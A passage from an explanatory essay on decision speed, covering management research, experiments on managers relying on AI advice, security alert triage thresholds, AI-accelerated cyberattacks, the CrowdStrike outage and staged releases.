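Larger studies only partly support the link. Judge and Miller (1991) found that faster decisions went with better performance only in industries that change quickly ("high-velocity environments"). In all the environments they studied, decision makers who considered more options at once tended to decide faster. Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, followed 318 chief executives from 1996 to 2000 and found that the firms of those who decided faster went on to have higher growth and profits.

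*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) also cites contrary results, including a study in which new firms that decided fast were less likely to survive. The researchers suspected that the effect of speed depended on whether a firm could withstand a mistake. They studied 117 strategic decisions at British firms, asking one executive how fast the team had decided and a colleague how well the decision had met its aims. On average, speed had no clear relation to quality, but this average combined two opposite patterns.

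| Conditions | What faster decisions went with |
|---|---|
| Rapid change, ample resources | Better decisions |
| Rapid change, scarce resources | Worse decisions |
| Slow change | No clear difference |

Shepherd and colleagues' explanation is that a firm with money and room to grow can correct a bad choice, while a firm without them may not survive it. This would also explain why studies that look only at the pace of change have conflicting results. The explanation is plausible, but the survey measured resources, not whether firms had reversed any decisions, and 117 cases are few for separating so many conditions.

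All of these studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A firm with growing sales can approve projects quickly because failure would not ruin it, so success may cause speed. Baum and Wally reduce this problem by measuring speed first and performance later, but they can't remove it, because firms that do well one year tend to do well the next. Good management might also cause both speed and success. Eisenhardt's fast firms controlled their finances closely, which would have helped them at any pace.

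Survivorship bias can also mislead, because researchers can rarely interview firms that have failed. Suppose that of 100 fast firms, 40 prosper, 20 merely survive and 40 fail, while of 100 slow firms, 50 prosper, 40 merely survive and 10 fail. A survey of the survivors would find 67% of the fast firms prospering and only 56% of the slow ones, even though slow firms were more likely to prosper when all 200 are counted.

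The finding about method is more useful than the one about performance. An executive can use current figures and compare several options at once without first establishing whether speed improves performance, and both practices seem likely to make decisions better as well as faster.

### Managers with AI advice

AI could keep figures up to date and draft several options at once with little effort. No company will choose at random how long to consider a merger, so the experiments on AI advice use smaller tasks. Those that time people have mostly tested professionals below the top level.

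*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as devising and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work, and the weaker ones gained most. The researchers designed another task so that interview notes would change the conclusion suggested by a spreadsheet, and on this task consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two people without it, and took about a sixth less time than one person without it. Evaluators, rather than customers, judged the ideas.

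Today's models would probably solve the consulting task on which GPT-4's output misled consultants. But any model will get some tasks wrong, and the consultants could not tell from the output whether theirs was one of them.

*Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem alone, with GPT-4o, or with specialised AI assistants that led them through stating and testing a theory of how the business would create value. GPT-4o modestly improved the quality of their work, as rated by experts. The specialised assistants did not improve quality on average, but they helped experienced managers without making them overconfident. Highly educated managers grew more confident without producing better strategies. A board that judged proposals by the managers' confidence would therefore have overrated some of those from highly educated managers.

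Forecasting shows a similar problem. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Those who consulted ChatGPT made more optimistic and less accurate share-price forecasts than those who talked to colleagues. One such test can't establish much about accuracy, because any optimistic forecast would look bad if the market fell. The comparison is still a good one, because the alternative to asking AI is often talking to a sceptical colleague, and a quick answer can replace that conversation.

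As AI drafts more of the work, managers spend more of their time approving it. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026) argues that this moves people from deliberating to validating a machine's options. Its evidence is themes in 388 documents, which can show writers' concerns but not how managers behave.

In the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested approval directly by asking 1,261 finance and personnel managers to check documents containing deliberate errors. All the managers saw the same documents, but they were told that these came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The label made no clear difference overall, but it did among the 23% of managers whose companies list AI agents on their organisation charts. By the paper's percentages, these managers caught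 about 44% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 37% when they thought an AI employee had. With the AI employee label, they also asked for a further review more often, about 72% of the time instead of 50%, and held themselves less responsible.

For those managers, the label made approval slower and less accurate. This effect comes from a subgroup of fewer than 300 people, so the result needs to be replicated. The 44% is worrying whatever the label, because these were experienced reviewers looking at documents from their own field.

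Telling people how to work with AI does not reliably help either. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees at a large American retailer the same AI tool and asked some pairs to follow a set procedure for using it together. The procedure was associated with lower-quality documents.

### Detection, triage and response

A security team's work has three stages. In detection, software watches for signs of intrusion, such as a laptop suddenly copying thousands of files. In triage, an analyst or a program works out which alerts are probably real and urgent. In response, the team blocks an account, cuts a machine off from the network or restores damaged files.

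AI can now do much of the triage of security alerts by gathering the related records and suggesting an explanation, which an analyst accepts or rejects. But people may not be good at such quick judgements. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, staff typically decided in six to eight seconds. They followed 22.8% of the AI's suggestions when these fitted the customer's problem and 19.1% when they did not, so acceptance was at best a weak sign that a suggestion was right. Security analysts have different training and more at stake, but a manager who relies on their approval should measure how well they tell good suggestions from bad ones.

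Waiting for certainty gives an intruder time to spread, while acting on every alert keeps interrupting people's work. As in the stopping problem, the right threshold for acting depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose an intruder on a laptop would do £100,000 of damage by reaching the company's servers, and has a 20% chance of reaching them before an analyst looks at the alert. The expected loss from waiting is then £20,000 if the alert is real. If acting at once would stop the intruder, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by £20,000, exceeds the cost of the action.

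| Immediate action | Cost | Act if the chance of a real attack exceeds | The same, if the intruder has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off one laptop | £50 | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| Take the payment system offline | £5,000 | 25% | 6% |

Software can reasonably cut off a laptop on an alert that is almost certainly false, because one person loses only an hour of work. Taking the payment system offline requires much stronger evidence. When intruders move faster, less evidence is needed for either action, so a company that responds sensibly will interrupt its own work more often. An attacker who learns which signal makes the software shut down the payment system can also fake that signal.

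### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers ran automated security-testing software on cheap open models or on better ones through illegally resold access. The agency said that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold to use later.

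Automation can make a familiar attack more dangerous by letting attackers try it more often, even if a company's defences stay the same. Suppose attackers try a given weakness at random times, once every 30 days on average, and the company takes a week to install the update that fixes it. The chance of an attack during that week is 21%. If automation lets attackers try every three days on average, the chance rises to 90%, and the company would have to install the update within about 17 hours to bring it back to 21%.

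AI also speeds up the search for weaknesses, which gives defenders more updates to install. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of weaknesses in one update. The project behind Linux, the operating system on many servers, fixed more than a thousand in a single month.

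Defenders can't simply copy the attackers' methods. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs only a method that works, while a defender who wants to restart the payroll server needs the agreement of the people who run it, and a failed experiment there stops everyone's pay. Better AI shortens the technical part of the defender's work but does little to shorten the negotiation.

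On 1 December the NCSC told companies to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing updates within hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so it measured the models' ability to attack but not how they would fare against people defending the network. Exposing fewer systems is the safer half of the advice because it reduces the number of urgent decisions, whereas installing updates within hours leaves little time to check them.

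### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update describing new signs of attack. It crashed their Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

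The cause was an ordinary programming error. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update's format had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates allowed any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a specific value there, and when the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have and crashed the whole operating system. CrowdStrike had run an automatic check on the update, but the checking program was also written to expect 21 values, so it missed the error. An officer who reviews a target using only the targeting software's evidence can miss the software's errors for the same reason.

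CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. These precautions did not cover smaller updates, which went to everyone at once because they were meant to stop new attacks quickly. Installing the faulty update on a few ordinary Windows machines first would have revealed the problem within minutes.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover. Many of their machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

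### Acting early in ways that can be undone

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small share of machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and sends it to the rest if they do. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to one machine in a hundred and waited 15 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The other machines would have gone without the new protection for those 15 minutes. To compare the two risks, suppose that one update in a thousand is as bad as this one, and that the attack an update is meant to stop breaks into one in 100,000 unprotected machines every hour. Across 8.5 million machines, staging the release prevents about 8,400 crashes per update on average and allows about 21 more break-ins. Staging is the better choice unless a break-in is more than about 400 times as bad as a crash. If AI makes the attacks a hundred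 times as frequent, that threshold falls to about four times. The company might then shorten the wait to five minutes or start with more machines, but it would seldom have reason to skip the first stage.

Releasing an update in stages works only if the fault appears quickly and the first machines to receive the update resemble the rest. A slow data leak, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed until long after everyone has the update.

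Companies can treat some strategic choices the same way. Suppose a retailer has a new service with an even chance of success. Launching it in every shop would gain £10 million if it works and lose £8 million if it doesn't. A trial in a few shops costs £500,000, predicts the national result correctly 80% of the time, and delays the launch, which would reduce the gain to £9 million.

| Approach | Expected profit |
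|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | £1.0 million |
| Trial first | £2.3 million |
| Trial first, but a rival copies the idea and halves the remaining gain | £0.5 million |

The trial more than doubles the expected profit, mainly by preventing most of the bad launches. It stops being worthwhile if it reveals too much to competitors. Shepherd and colleagues make the same point about entering new markets, where competitors also learn from the first firm's experience. Some choices, such as buying a factory, can't be tested on a small scale.

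A firm that cannot run a trial can still prepare a way out. Zap kept a line of credit in reserve while it negotiated. Executives at Triumph, another of Eisenhardt's fast firms, planned for the worst outcome of each major decision, which one of them called "knowing your way out". This preparation takes some work, but it lets the firm commit sooner, on less evidence than an irreversible choice would need.

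Security teams do best when they isolate a suspicious laptop before wiping it. Cutting it off from the network takes seconds and stops an intruder from spreading, and an analyst can reconnect it within minutes if the alert was false. Wiping the laptop also removes the intruder, but it destroys the evidence of how they got in and which other machines they reached. Once the laptop is isolated, the team can take an hour to find out what happened before wiping anything.
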